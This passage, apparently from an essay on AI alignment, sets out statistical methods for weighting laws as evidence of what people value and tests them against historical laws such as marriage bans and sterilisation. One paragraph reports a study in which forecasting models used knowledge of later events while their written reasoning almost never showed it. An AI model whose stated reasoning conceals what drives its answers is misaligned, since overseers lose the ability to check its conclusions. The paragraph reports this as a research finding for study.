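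The model needs more surveys than most researchers have. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each number the model estimates. If 50 of 200 proposals passed, the researcher can estimate about five numbers. A model trained only on abortion, guns and taxes could also be wrong about florists' licences.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Since surveys cover so few laws, it would help to measure reliability without them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They had medical records in mind, but the observers could be state legislatures, and the unknown answer could be whether most people in a region support a proposal. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that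 the method alternates between:

1. Use the current estimates of each legislature's reliability to calculate the probability that most people support each proposal.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each legislature's reliability again.

The calculation often starts from a majority vote and repeats until the estimates settle. Suppose three legislatures have estimated reliabilities of 90%, 70% and 60%. The most reliable one passes a ban, and the other two reject it. Starting from even odds, the odds that most people support the ban are 0.9/0.1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. The next step re-estimates the reliabilities and attributes most of the error to the two legislatures that rejected the ban.

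The method's key assumption, stated in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that the sources' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. Shared bias violates this assumption. Suppose a growers' lobby gets its way on farm laws in eight of ten states, while legislators in the other two follow the voters. The method can't distinguish agreement caused by shared bias from agreement caused by accuracy, so it treats the eight captured legislatures' common answer as the truth. It then rates those eight as reliable and the other two as unreliable.

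Tests on language models suggest how serious this can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers language tasks with 100 human answers per item. By the effective-number formula used earlier for states, the nine were worth about two independent judges. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times, compared with less than once expected if their errors had been independent. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli gave these methods the correct answers.

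Choosing better sources doesn't necessarily help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the most accurate models had an average error correlation of 0.56 and made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The best panels mixed these models with openly available ones. Likewise, a jury verdict may add more to a set of statutes than a statute from another well-staffed legislature would.

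*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the shared influences directly and cuts errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods. But someone still has to decide which hidden pattern is the truth. One version of the method assumes that it is the strongest pattern the judges share, which in the farm example would be the lobby's wishes. Alternatively, Zhao and colleagues suggest identifying it with a small set of items that people have rated. For laws, a few dozen good surveys could do the same by showing whether the legislatures agree with the public or only with each other.

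Dawid-Skene can still be better than trusting one source completely. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased estimates of medical tests' accuracy, but that treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse.

### A formula for three laws

Few observers have enough surveys to fit a full model. A practical compromise is to use gates for clear questions, scores for matters of degree, and whatever surveys exist to set the numbers:

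weight = gate × lower of (pedigree, capture) × lower of (age, enforcement)

The gate is 0 or 1. A conflict between wording and purpose has no score of its own, because it is only a reason to check the other scores. Surveys and other jurisdictions' laws enter as separate evidence. The observer then combines all the laws that bear on one claim:

odds after = odds before × (ratio of law 1)^(weight of law 1) × (ratio of law 2)^(weight of law 2) × …

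Statisticians use the same device, called the power prior, to borrow from old data. An exponent of 0.2 makes an old trial of 1,000 patients count as roughly 200, according to the rule of thumb in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026). *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) gives each of several old datasets its own exponent, which is the closest parallel to giving each law its own weight.

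Statisticians have argued about how to choose the exponent since Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the method in 2000. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that when the exponent is estimated from the data, in common settings it goes to 0 if a lot of old and new data conflict, but does not go to 1 if they agree. An observer who set weights this way could learn to reject misleading laws but would never give full weight to sound ones.

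The example below uses illustrative inputs for an imaginary American state. Legislators last deliberately chose its murder ban 5 years ago, its adultery ban 50 years ago and its florist rule 15 years ago. The age scores use a 30-year half-life.

| Illustrative input | Murder ban | Adultery ban | Florist licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about most residents | They want the state to punish murder | They want the state to punish adultery | They want florists to need a licence |
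| Odds before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 99 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedigree | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Capture | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Age | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

| Result | Murder ban | Adultery ban | Florist licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Discounted ratio | 99^0.81 = 41 | 4^0.16 = 1.25 | 2.5^0.14 = 1.14 |
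| Probability that the claim is true | 98% | 56% | 53% |
| Probability without discounting | 99% | 80% | 71% |

The 56% is the probability that a majority wants adultery punished, not the share of residents who do. The discount hardly affects the evidence from the murder ban, but it removes most of the apparent evidence from the other two laws.

If a second law bears on the same claim, the observer multiplies the odds again. Suppose the state also lets couples divorce without proving adultery or any other fault. Legislators would have passed that law with probability 0.4 if most people wanted adultery punished and 0.8 if they did not, a ratio of 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.71. Multiplying the previous odds of 1.25 by 0.71 gives 0.88, and the probability falls from 56% to 47%. These inputs are also illustrative.

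### Counting age and disuse twice

Prosecutors ignore the adultery ban largely because it is old and opinion has moved on, so its age and its disuse are mostly the same evidence. Multiplying all four scores would cut the ban's weight from 0.16 to 0.048 and the probability from 56% to 52%. The error grows with the number of laws. Ten such independent laws would give a probability of 90% at a weight of 0.16 each, but 66% at 0.048.

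The remedy is to group tests that detect the same problem and count each group once, as the formula does by taking the lower score. However, one careless low score then determines the whole group's score. Averaging age and enforcement instead would give the adultery ban 57%, so the choice hardly matters here.

Correlation alone doesn't show which tests belong together. The OECD handbook describes two measures of online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, that had a correlation of 0.88 but could be either duplicates or measures of different things. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers ideally use their knowledge of how medical tests work to specify in advance which ones depend on each other. An observer of laws can do the same by asking what would cause each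 low score.

### Weights that depend on one guess

The florist rule's weight depends heavily on the capture score of 0.2. In the earlier survey example, 200 proposals could only narrow this score to between 0 and about 0.6. Across that range, the rule's weight runs from 0 to 0.42, and the probability of majority support runs from 50% to 60%. If an AI system treated anything above 55% as public support, its conclusion would depend on this one guess.

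The remedy is to publish the range as well as the central figure. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, did this for a ranking of 139 economies. They recalculated it 5,000 times with different weights, averaging rules and treatments of missing data. The 90% interval was less than 10 places wide for 85 economies and more than 20 places wide for seven. The auditors advised against taking those seven ranks at face value. More than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places in editions up to 2016, before the index began to require more complete data. An observer could refuse to score a law when most of the test results are missing.

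The range should also cover different ways of applying a weight. *From priors to performance* (2026) compares the power prior with a method that mixes a prior based on old data with a vague one. Applied to the murder ban, the mixture method would treat the weight of 0.81 as an 81% chance that the law is informative. If an uninformative law would exist with probability 0.5 whatever people wanted, the ratio would be about 8.7 instead of 41, and the probability 90% instead of 98%. The conclusion would be the same, but held with less confidence.

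### Tuning the weights

A designer who has seen the results can adjust the weights until the answer is the one they want, perhaps without meaning to. For example, a designer who thinks adultery is a private matter could defend choosing a half-life of 10 years, which would lower the probability for the adultery ban to 51%. Another who wants adultery punished could defend choosing 120 years, and could raise the enforcement score to 1 by arguing that prosecutors rarely hear about adultery. Together, these choices would raise the probability to 70%.

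The remedy is to fix the scoring rules and weights, and publish them with a date, before calculating any results. If a result then reveals a real mistake, the designer should record the correction and the reason for it, apply it to every law, and report the results before and after. Applying it to every law discourages special pleading. For example, the 10-year half-life would also lower the murder ban to 95%.

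### Who sets the weights

The objection to discounting is that it indirectly brings the designer's values back in. Nay prefers law to ethics partly because it is unclear who would get a say in choosing the ethics, and it is just as unclear who would get a say in choosing the weights. A designer could push a system's conclusions towards newer or older attitudes by changing the half-life, without ever writing down a moral principle. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers typically write the specifications for today's AI systems, and that important choices are often opaque and lack enough public input. Weights could make this worse because they look like technical settings.

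The usual reply is that equal weights are a choice too. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns that equal weighting can disguise the lack of a good reason for it. If every section of a legal code counts equally, a subject with thirty sections gets thirty times the influence of a subject with one, and the groups that got the most laws passed get the most influence.

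The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights. Equal weights are at least hard to manipulate, so a designer who uses unequal ones should have evidence about how a law was made or used. The charge is hardest to answer for estimates of what people ought to value, because no one can check those with a survey.

It would help to decide whose values to estimate, and in what sense, separately from how closely particular laws follow those values. The first is a political question, which an elected body or a citizens' panel has a better claim to settle than a developer. The second is mostly a question for researchers. Where evidence is lacking, a panel could use what the OECD handbook calls budget allocation, in which each member divides a fixed number of points among the tests. The method works best with no more than 10 to 12 items. Members should see descriptions of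 the tests but not the laws, because otherwise they may choose weights that favor the laws they like.

The public has to be able to follow the result, whoever decides. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* tells designers to consider whether they can communicate their weights to their audience. This favours a short formula over a complicated model, unless the model is clearly more accurate.

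### What an auditor should ask to see

1. The target population, the date and the sense of "value", in writing.
2. A dated copy of the weights from before the first results, and a record of every later change.
3. Every law that the designer considered, including those that a gate excluded, with the reason.
4. The evidence for each score, and the scores that a second person gave independently.
5. The groups of tests, with an explanation of why each group belongs together.
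6. The results with every weight set to 1, and across a reasonable range of weights and combining rules.
7. The error rate on surveyed laws that the designer did not use to set the weights.

The auditor should be able to rerun the whole calculation from these records. If a conclusion about a law reverses within the reasonable range, the designer should report that law as undecided, and an AI system should not treat either answer as the public's view.

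## Designing a retrospective test

A retrospective test checks a weighting rule against later history, so unlike a survey, it can expose errors on laws that pollsters never asked about. A researcher picks a past date, such as 1900, applies the rule to the laws of that time using only what people could have known then, and compares the weights with what happened next. A good rule would discount the laws that the same society later repudiated (rejected as wrong, not merely replaced) and would not discount the laws that lasted.

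### The procedure

1. Choose several dates, and a fixed waiting period after each, such as 60 years. Nobody has had much time to repudiate a law from 2015, so its survival proves little.
2. Draw a random sample of the laws in force at each date. If it contains too few repudiated laws, add more, but keep a record of how common they were in the random sample.
3. Define repudiation in writing, and have people who have not seen the weights label each law.
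4. Fix the rule and publish it with a date.
5. Collect the evidence on each law from sources that existed at the chosen date, and calculate the weights.
6. Count the errors, and compare them with those of a simple baseline, such as giving every law a weight of 1.

The fifth step is harder than it looks because V-Dem's experts know each country's later history when they rate its institutions as of 1900, and historians may have found proof of a company's lobbying campaign in letters that no outsider could read at the time.

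Hindsight can also enter through the discounting rule itself. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, study whether language models that read old US central bank statements are forecasting the economy or remembering it. One of their comparison methods only counts phrases from a list, but they do not treat it as free of hindsight, because the people who designed it had seen the bank's later language. Similarly, anyone who writes a question about who could vote has heard of apartheid. A partial remedy is to develop the rule on one country's history and test it on another's.

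### Scoring the rule

A method can err by leaving full weight on a misleading law (a missed discount) or by cutting the weight of a sound one (a false discount). To count these errors simply, a researcher can treat any weight below 0.5 as a discount. In this invented example, society later repudiated 20 of the 200 laws in the sample.

| Rule | Missed discounts | False discounts | Correct on the 20 repudiated laws | Correct on all 200 laws |
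|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full weight on every law | 20 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Discount every law | 0 | 180 | 100% | 10% |
| The rule under test | 6 | 27 | 70% | 84% |

A test that used only repudiated laws would give a perfect score to a rule that discounts every law. Including lasting laws lowers that rule's score, but because repudiation is rare, the overall percentage then favours a rule that weights all laws equally. Averaging the success rates for the two groups avoids both problems. Both crude rules then score 50%, while the rule under test, which discounts 70% of the repudiated laws and gives full weight to 85% of the lasting ones, scores 77.5%.

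Even so, the rule may not be worth using. Compared with equal weights, it fixes 14 errors but introduces 27, so it is an improvement only if a missed discount does about twice as much harm as a false one. The researcher should decide how harmful each type of error is before seeing the counts.

Cutting the scale at 0.5 also treats a weight of 0.49 as quite different from 0.51. The researcher can avoid this by calculating the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lasting law has a higher weight than a randomly chosen repudiated one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for both crude rules and 1 for a rule that ranks every lasting law above every repudiated one.

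Weighting all laws equally is an easy baseline to beat. Two tougher baselines are discounting laws by age alone and discounting any law that singles out a minority. If the full rule does no better than these, its other tests have not improved its results.

### Roe, Dobbs and the labels

A researcher labelling laws in 2010 might have marked the Texas abortion ban, which *Roe v. Wade* had made unenforceable, as repudiated, and credited any method that discounted it. That label no longer fits because *Dobbs* overruled *Roe*, and it could change again. *Lessons from Lawrence* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that a future court should overrule *Dobbs*, much as *Lawrence v. Texas* overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 decision that let states punish gay sex.

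Part of the trouble comes from treating a court's decision as society's. *Roe* is good evidence of what seven justices thought, but a label should rest on what voters or their representatives did when they were free to choose. By that standard, the labels differ between states. Arizona has repudiated its 1864 ban, whereas Texas legislators passed a new near-total ban in 2021 to take effect if *Roe* were overturned.

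Historians also disagree about what the old laws were. The *Dobbs* majority relied on a count of 28 states, out of 37, that banned abortion throughout pregnancy when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted in 1868. *Lessons from Lawrence* puts the number as low as 16. State courts had read some of the bans as applying only after quickening, the first noticeable movement of the fetus, and two states outlawed poisons but not surgery. A researcher who sampled statutes by their wording could therefore label a ban that never existed in practice.

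Labels should also specify the value that people rejected. In *Bowers*, the Court counted 32 states with sodomy laws in 1868, but in *Lawrence* it replied that these laws were aimed at non-procreative sex in general and that officials rarely enforced them against consenting adults in private. When such a law ended, people might have stopped condemning gay relationships, or contraception, or neither.

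No definition will settle every case, so labellers need a third category for contested laws, and the researcher should report the results with and without them. In the invented example, suppose 4 of the 20 repudiated laws are contested. Without them, the rule's success rate on repudiated laws could be from 63% to 88%, depending on how many of the four it caught.

### Changed values

Some laws that were later repudiated were accurate evidence of what people wanted at the time. If most people in 1900 wanted a law that their grandchildren were ashamed of, a rule that estimates majority preference in 1900 should not discount it, but the test would count this as an error. Repudiation is a fairer label when the rule estimates considered judgment, but only if people changed their minds because of arguments and facts that were already available in 1900.

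To separate the two, the researcher needs evidence of opinion from the time, such as a referendum within a few years of the law. If most people opposed a repudiated law even then, and the rule did not discount it, the rule truly missed a discount. The rule must not have used the same evidence. If the rule discounts a law because women could not vote, and the test labels the law as one to discount for the same reason, the rule will pass even if few women objected to the law.

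A reversal can also happen without any lasting change in values. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked more than 400 people, in several sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues think AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those from tiredness or inattention, though choices alone seldom reveal the cause. Random changes mostly cancel out in a large electorate, but if 51% of voters approve a law and 51% later reject it, a labeller has little reason to call the law repudiated.

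### Related cases and missing voices

Twenty repudiated laws may provide much less information than 20 independent ones would. If several are segregation laws from neighbouring states, one mistake about segregation will produce errors on all of them. By the effective-number formula used earlier for states, 20 laws whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 3 independent ones.

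Repudiations also cluster in time, as American ones did in the 1950s and 1960s. Arunkumar and colleagues had a similar problem with years of strong economic growth. They slid the list of outcomes along the calendar, which keeps the clusters intact, and checked how often a misaligned list fitted the model's answers as well as the true one. With 25 years of data there are only 25 alignments, so even a perfect fit could not bring the probability of a chance match below 1 in 25. For laws grouped into ten decades, the limit would be 1 in 10, which is too weak to establish much.

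The people whose objections matter most left the fewest records. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, note that surviving texts over-represent literate people with ties to institutions, because the chance to write, publish and preserve texts was so unequal. A rule that relies on recorded opposition will therefore detect little from a group that officials kept out of schools and newspapers. The researcher should mark that group's objections as missing data, not treat the silence as consent.

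### AI judges that know the ending

A language model could score thousands of old laws, but its training data includes what happened later. A model asked to judge the Group Areas Act as of 1950 might give it a low score because the training data covers the end of apartheid. The rule would then pass the test because of the model's hindsight.

Telling the model to forget later events is not enough. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards, so if the instruction had worked, the models would have been equally accurate on both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).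 Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier events. It removed 33% on politics and geopolitics and 91% on business, perhaps because the models' training data covers elections much more than company results. For famous repudiated laws, the figure would probably be near the low end of this range.

The later questions might simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended further into that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, did worse, scoring 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions whose answers neither model could have seen.

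Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal whether its forecast benefited from knowledge of later events. Almost none of the written reasoning mentioned later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from this knowledge. Models trained specifically to reason showed the least trace of it in their explanations and had the largest remaining advantage from it.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested the approach on three kinds of question and reported both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results from prompts based on recall than from plain instructions. The gains were largest where the later knowledge was only causally related to the question, as it usually is with laws. For example, knowledge of the civil rights movement can influence how a model scores the debate over a segregation law, even if the model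 never mentions the movement.

A researcher can measure a judge's hindsight by withholding the evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Models with no access to the outcomes still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, because their guesses about eras and dates happened to match the outcomes. Six of seven modern models did better than a comparison group without that access, which suggests they had memorized outcomes. For laws, the researcher would give the judge only a title, place and date, and ask whether people later repudiated the law. The researcher would then measure hindsight as the amount by which the judge beats a model with no access to the outcomes, since even that model may beat chance.

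### Models trained only on old text

Such a comparison needs models whose training data stops at a known date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several families of such models. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. With such a series, a researcher can compare versions from just before and just after a repudiation. Arunkumar and colleagues tried an equivalent comparison with economic growth but had too few outcomes to detect a difference.

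A cutoff works only if the documents are dated correctly. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1700 to 1913. An early version could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the likely source to the journal of the US House of Representatives. Library records date the journal to 1789, when the series began, so later volumes had passed the filter. This error is a particular risk when testing laws, because statutes and legislative records often appear in long-running series.

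*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports similar leaks in a larger model trained on text from before 1931. The model contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version contained information about Roosevelt's New Deal.

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on 1,744 historical events. By their looser standard, the conversational version of talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff and only 53% of those before it. For the leakiest version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 0.6% and 20%. The low figures for later events therefore partly reflect the models' limited recall of historical events in general.

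Teaching a model to answer questions can introduce modern ideas even if its pretraining data contained none. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the cutoff to the instruction data as well. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers and concede that this shaped talkie's behaviour anachronistically. TypewriterLM's trainers limited its example answers to words from old source passages and common function words, but they acknowledge that values from after 1913 could have leaked in and would be difficult to detect. For judging laws, leaked values are a more serious problem than leaked facts, such as the existence of the United Nations.

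These models are also weak. On a set of hard school science questions, TypewriterLM did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, so it may not be able to apply a rule with several steps. For now, date-limited models are more useful for measuring a modern judge's hindsight than for replacing the judge.

They also can't stand in for public opinion. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie with a modern model on 12 moral questions, including interracial marriage and paid work for married women, and the two took opposite sides on ten. That is a large gap between eras, but talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available Gallup poll on only five of eight questions. The polls date from 1936 or later, so some of the mismatch may reflect real changes in opinion.

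### ProgressGym and later work

The closest published precedent tests alignment methods on changing values in general, not on laws. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including legal documents, and trained two models for each of nine centuries to act as stand-ins for people of the time. They set an AI system three challenges:

- follow people's values as they change from century to century
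- predict the values of later centuries
- interact with people whose values it also influences, without holding back moral progress

They scored the results by using moral questionnaires to place each model on 19 dimensions and measuring how close the system came to the stand-ins. The first challenge is like estimating what people valued in 1900, and the second is like discounting the laws they would later repudiate. A method can be good at one and bad at the other, which is another reason to state the target before testing a discounting rule. Scoring the second challenge by closeness to later centuries and counting every repudiated law as a mistake both treat later values as correct, whatever they are.

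The best approach depended on the training method. Retraining the system on each century's preferences did best at both following and predicting with one standard method, while projecting past trends forward did best at both with another. Qiu and colleagues call these findings exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. All 18 were versions of Llama 3, a modern model already trained on text about later centuries, so the medieval stand-ins had hindsight too.

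Later work deals with parts of the problem. The date-limited models of 2025 and 2026 remove most of the hindsight, though each covers a much shorter period. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tests a method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, but its designers chose each century's values by hand. Such a test can show whether the method recovers those values, but not whether anyone held them. A test of discounting would first need a set of past laws labelled as repudiated, lasting or contested, and none of these projects includes one.

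## Applying the tests to laws later repudiated

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of discounting on past laws. Scoring a few famous laws by hand is no substitute, because the scorer chooses the cases and knows how they ended. The results below show how the tests apply to real facts, but they do not validate the method.

Americans later repudiated compulsory sterilisation, Prohibition (the constitutional ban on making and selling alcoholic drinks), and laws against interracial marriage and sodomy. The Swiss repudiated the exclusion of women from voting. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the federal child labour rules of 1938 have lasted, so they serve as controls.

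The observer wants to know whether most adults governed by each law supported it at the stated date. The scores rely on facts that people could have known then, but the scoring rules are invented:

- **Pedigree:** 1 if the people the law burdened could vote when lawmakers last deliberately chose it, 0.5 if they could vote but not safely organise, and 0.2 if hardly any could vote.
- **Capture:** 0.4 if an organised group lobbied for the law and stood to gain materially, otherwise 1.
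- **Age:** a 30-year half-life, counted from the last deliberate choice.
- **Enforcement:** 1 if officials enforced the law or had not yet had time to, 0.5 if enforcement was patchy, and 0.2 if many people had broken the law for years at little risk.

Every law was valid at its date, so the validity gate is always 1. Each law's weight is the lower of its pedigree and capture scores, multiplied by the lower of its age and enforcement scores.

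| Law and date | Pedigree | Capture | Age | Enforcement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's marriage ban, 1948 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Virginia's marriage ban, 1967 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Virginia's sterilisation law, 1927 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Prohibition, 1920 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Prohibition, 1930 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| A century-old state sodomy law, 1961 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
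| Georgia's sodomy law, 1986 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Exclusion of Swiss women, 1959 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Civil Rights Act, 1964 (control) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Child labour rules, 1938 (control) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

If any weight below 0.5 counts as a discount, the rule discounts six of the eight entries for repudiated laws. It fails to discount California's marriage ban and Prohibition when it was new, and it wrongly discounts both controls. Its success rates of 75% on the repudiated entries and 0% on the controls average 37.5%, below the 50% that giving every law full weight would have scored.

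Other jurisdictions' laws and opinion polls are separate evidence:

| Law and date | Similar laws elsewhere | Opinion at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage bans, 1948 | 30 of 48 states | No Gallup poll until 1958 |
| Marriage bans, 1967 | 16 of 50 states | 48% for and 46% against making such marriages a crime (1965) |
| Sterilisation, 1927 | About 20 of 48 states | No national polls yet |
| Prohibition, 1920 | About 30 states had their own bans | No national polls yet |
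| Prohibition, 1930 | Several states had stopped helping to enforce it | In a magazine poll, 40% for repeal, 29% for relaxing it, 31% for keeping it |
| Sodomy laws, 1961 | All 50 states | Little polling on whether sodomy should be legal |
| Sodomy laws, 1986 | 24 of 50 states | Nearly even in 1985, but only about a third for legality by mid-1986 |
| Swiss women, 1959 | Hardly any other European democracy | 67% of male voters for exclusion |
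| Civil Rights Act, 1964 | About 30 states had laws on access to public places | About 60% in favour |
| Child labour, 1938 | Every state had some limits | Majorities for a constitutional amendment |

### Counting states and polling people about the marriage bans

In *Perez v. Sharp* (1948), the California Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage by four votes to three. Andrea Perez, whom the state classed as white, and Sylvester Davis, who was Black, had challenged a county clerk's refusal to give them a marriage licence. The ban dated from 1850, but the legislature had widened it as recently as 1933. In January of that year an appeals court ruled that the ban did not cover Filipinos, and by April the legislature had changed the law so that it did.

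The age score counts from 1933 because legislators amended the sentence containing the ban that year. But they were thinking about Filipinos, and the part about Black people had not changed since 1872. Counting from 1872 would cut the age score to 0.17, and the rule would then discount the ban.

The enforcement score is also debatable. Clerks refused licences, but a couple who could afford the train fare could marry in another state. According to one judge in the majority, California was the only state whose ban carried no penalty, which he took as a sign of "comparative indifference" among legislators. An enforcement score of 0.5 would put the weight at 0.5, the line between keeping and discounting the law.

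A comparison with other states would have supported the ban. The dissent counted 29 other states with similar laws, including six that had put them in their constitutions, and found no court that had struck one down. According to the ACLU's *The Leadup to Loving* (2017), no state had dropped its ban since Ohio in 1887. An observer could treat each state's law as evidence of national opinion, using the likelihood ratios from the earlier example (2.67 for a ban and 0.29 for none). If the correlation between states' errors is 0.3, the 30 bans in 48 states give a 61% probability that most Americans supported such bans.

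By the time the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), only 16 states still had them, and 14 others had repealed theirs in the previous 15 years. The same calculation gives a probability of just 15%.

Polls were much less clear. Gallup's *Americans Slow to Back Interracial Marriage* reports that in early 1965, 48% of Americans approved of laws making marriage between Black and white people a crime, and 46% disapproved. White Americans were divided by region, with Southerners approving by 72% to 24% and those elsewhere disapproving by 52% to 42%.

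A question about personal disapproval would have made the bans look more popular. In a 1968 international poll, 72% of Americans disapproved of marriages between white and nonwhite people, compared with 21% of Swedes and 25% of the French. Many of those Americans evidently did not want to send the couples to prison, so using their disapproval to check a criminal statute would have overestimated its support.

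### Virginia's excluded voters

The Lovings broke Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 by marrying in Washington, D.C., and returning home. In 1959 a judge gave them a one-year sentence, suspended for 25 years if they left the state. The law was clearly in force, and only its age and origins reduce its weight as evidence of values.

Poll taxes and literacy tests kept most Black Virginians from voting in 1924. That justifies the low pedigree score, but letting them vote might not have changed which side had the majority. Gallup found that 72% of white Southerners and nearly three in ten Black Southerners favoured the criminal laws. About 21% of Virginians were Black in 1960, so if Virginians thought like other Southerners, support in the state in 1965 was about 0.79 × 72% + 0.21 × 29%, or 63%. The act was therefore probably a fair guide to what the majority valued, though it was poor evidence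 of Black Virginians' values.

Organised groups were also behind the act. According to the Library of Virginia, John Powell, a pianist, and Earnest Cox, who sold real estate, founded the Anglo-Saxon Clubs of America in 1922. They recruited the state registrar, Walter Plecker, who wrote the first draft of the act. A year after their founding, the clubs had just over 400 members, mostly from Virginia's elite, and their leaders toured the state giving speeches. Both houses passed the bill within about five weeks of its introduction.

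The capture score is still 1, because the clubs wanted racial separation, not money. Counting any organised campaign as capture would lower the scores of Virginia's ban and of Prohibition, but it would also penalise almost any law that people had campaigned for. The act did contain one tailored exemption, which classed people with one-sixteenth or less Native American ancestry as white. The registrar's office explained that this protected the descendants of Pocahontas, whom prominent Virginia families claimed as an ancestor.

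### Carrie Buck and the sterilisation law

Virginia also passed a law in 1924 that let state institutions sterilise inmates whom officials considered hereditarily unfit. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* recounts that officials chose Carrie Buck for sterilisation after committing her to a state colony as "feebleminded". Her foster parents' nephew had allegedly raped her. The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one.

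The sterilisation law applied only to inmates of institutions, who had almost no political influence. Buck's lawyer objected to this unequal treatment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that sterilised inmates could go home and free places for others, which would bring the state nearer to equality. In Ely's terms, lawmakers had put the burden on people unlike themselves, and the pedigree test detects this without relying on any view about eugenics.

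The capture test supports the same conclusion. Cardinal News' *100 years ago Virginia authorized forced sterilizations and a paper genocide* (2024) reports that hospital superintendents helped get the law passed, and that two of their institutions later performed the most operations. The law also protected the superintendents from lawsuits, so they benefited materially whether or not they sincerely believed in eugenics.

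Enforcement data could have misled an observer of Virginia's sterilisation law in 1927. According to the University of Vermont, the state did not sterilise people widely until the Supreme Court had ruled. The rate was low because officials were waiting for legal certainty, so it was no sign that the public had rejected the law. The City of Charlottesville's *Buck v. Bell* records that legislators repealed the law's main parts in 1974. A later resolution of the state legislature, reproduced by the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library, put the number of victims between 7,450 and 8,300.

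Other states' laws would have given little indication that compulsory sterilisation would later be repudiated. Judges had struck down several sterilisation laws before 1927, but the number of states with such laws was rising. Someone who relied on the direction of change, as Stevens did in *Atkins*, might have concluded that a consensus in favour of compulsory sterilisation was growing.

### The Swiss referendum of 1959

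Switzerland's exclusion of women from voting passed nearly every procedural test. It was part of the constitution, and about 67% of voters in a national referendum on 1 February 1959 chose to keep it. No industry had bought that result, and voters had just reaffirmed the law, so it was not obsolete. The exception is any test of who could vote, since the referendum was open only to men.

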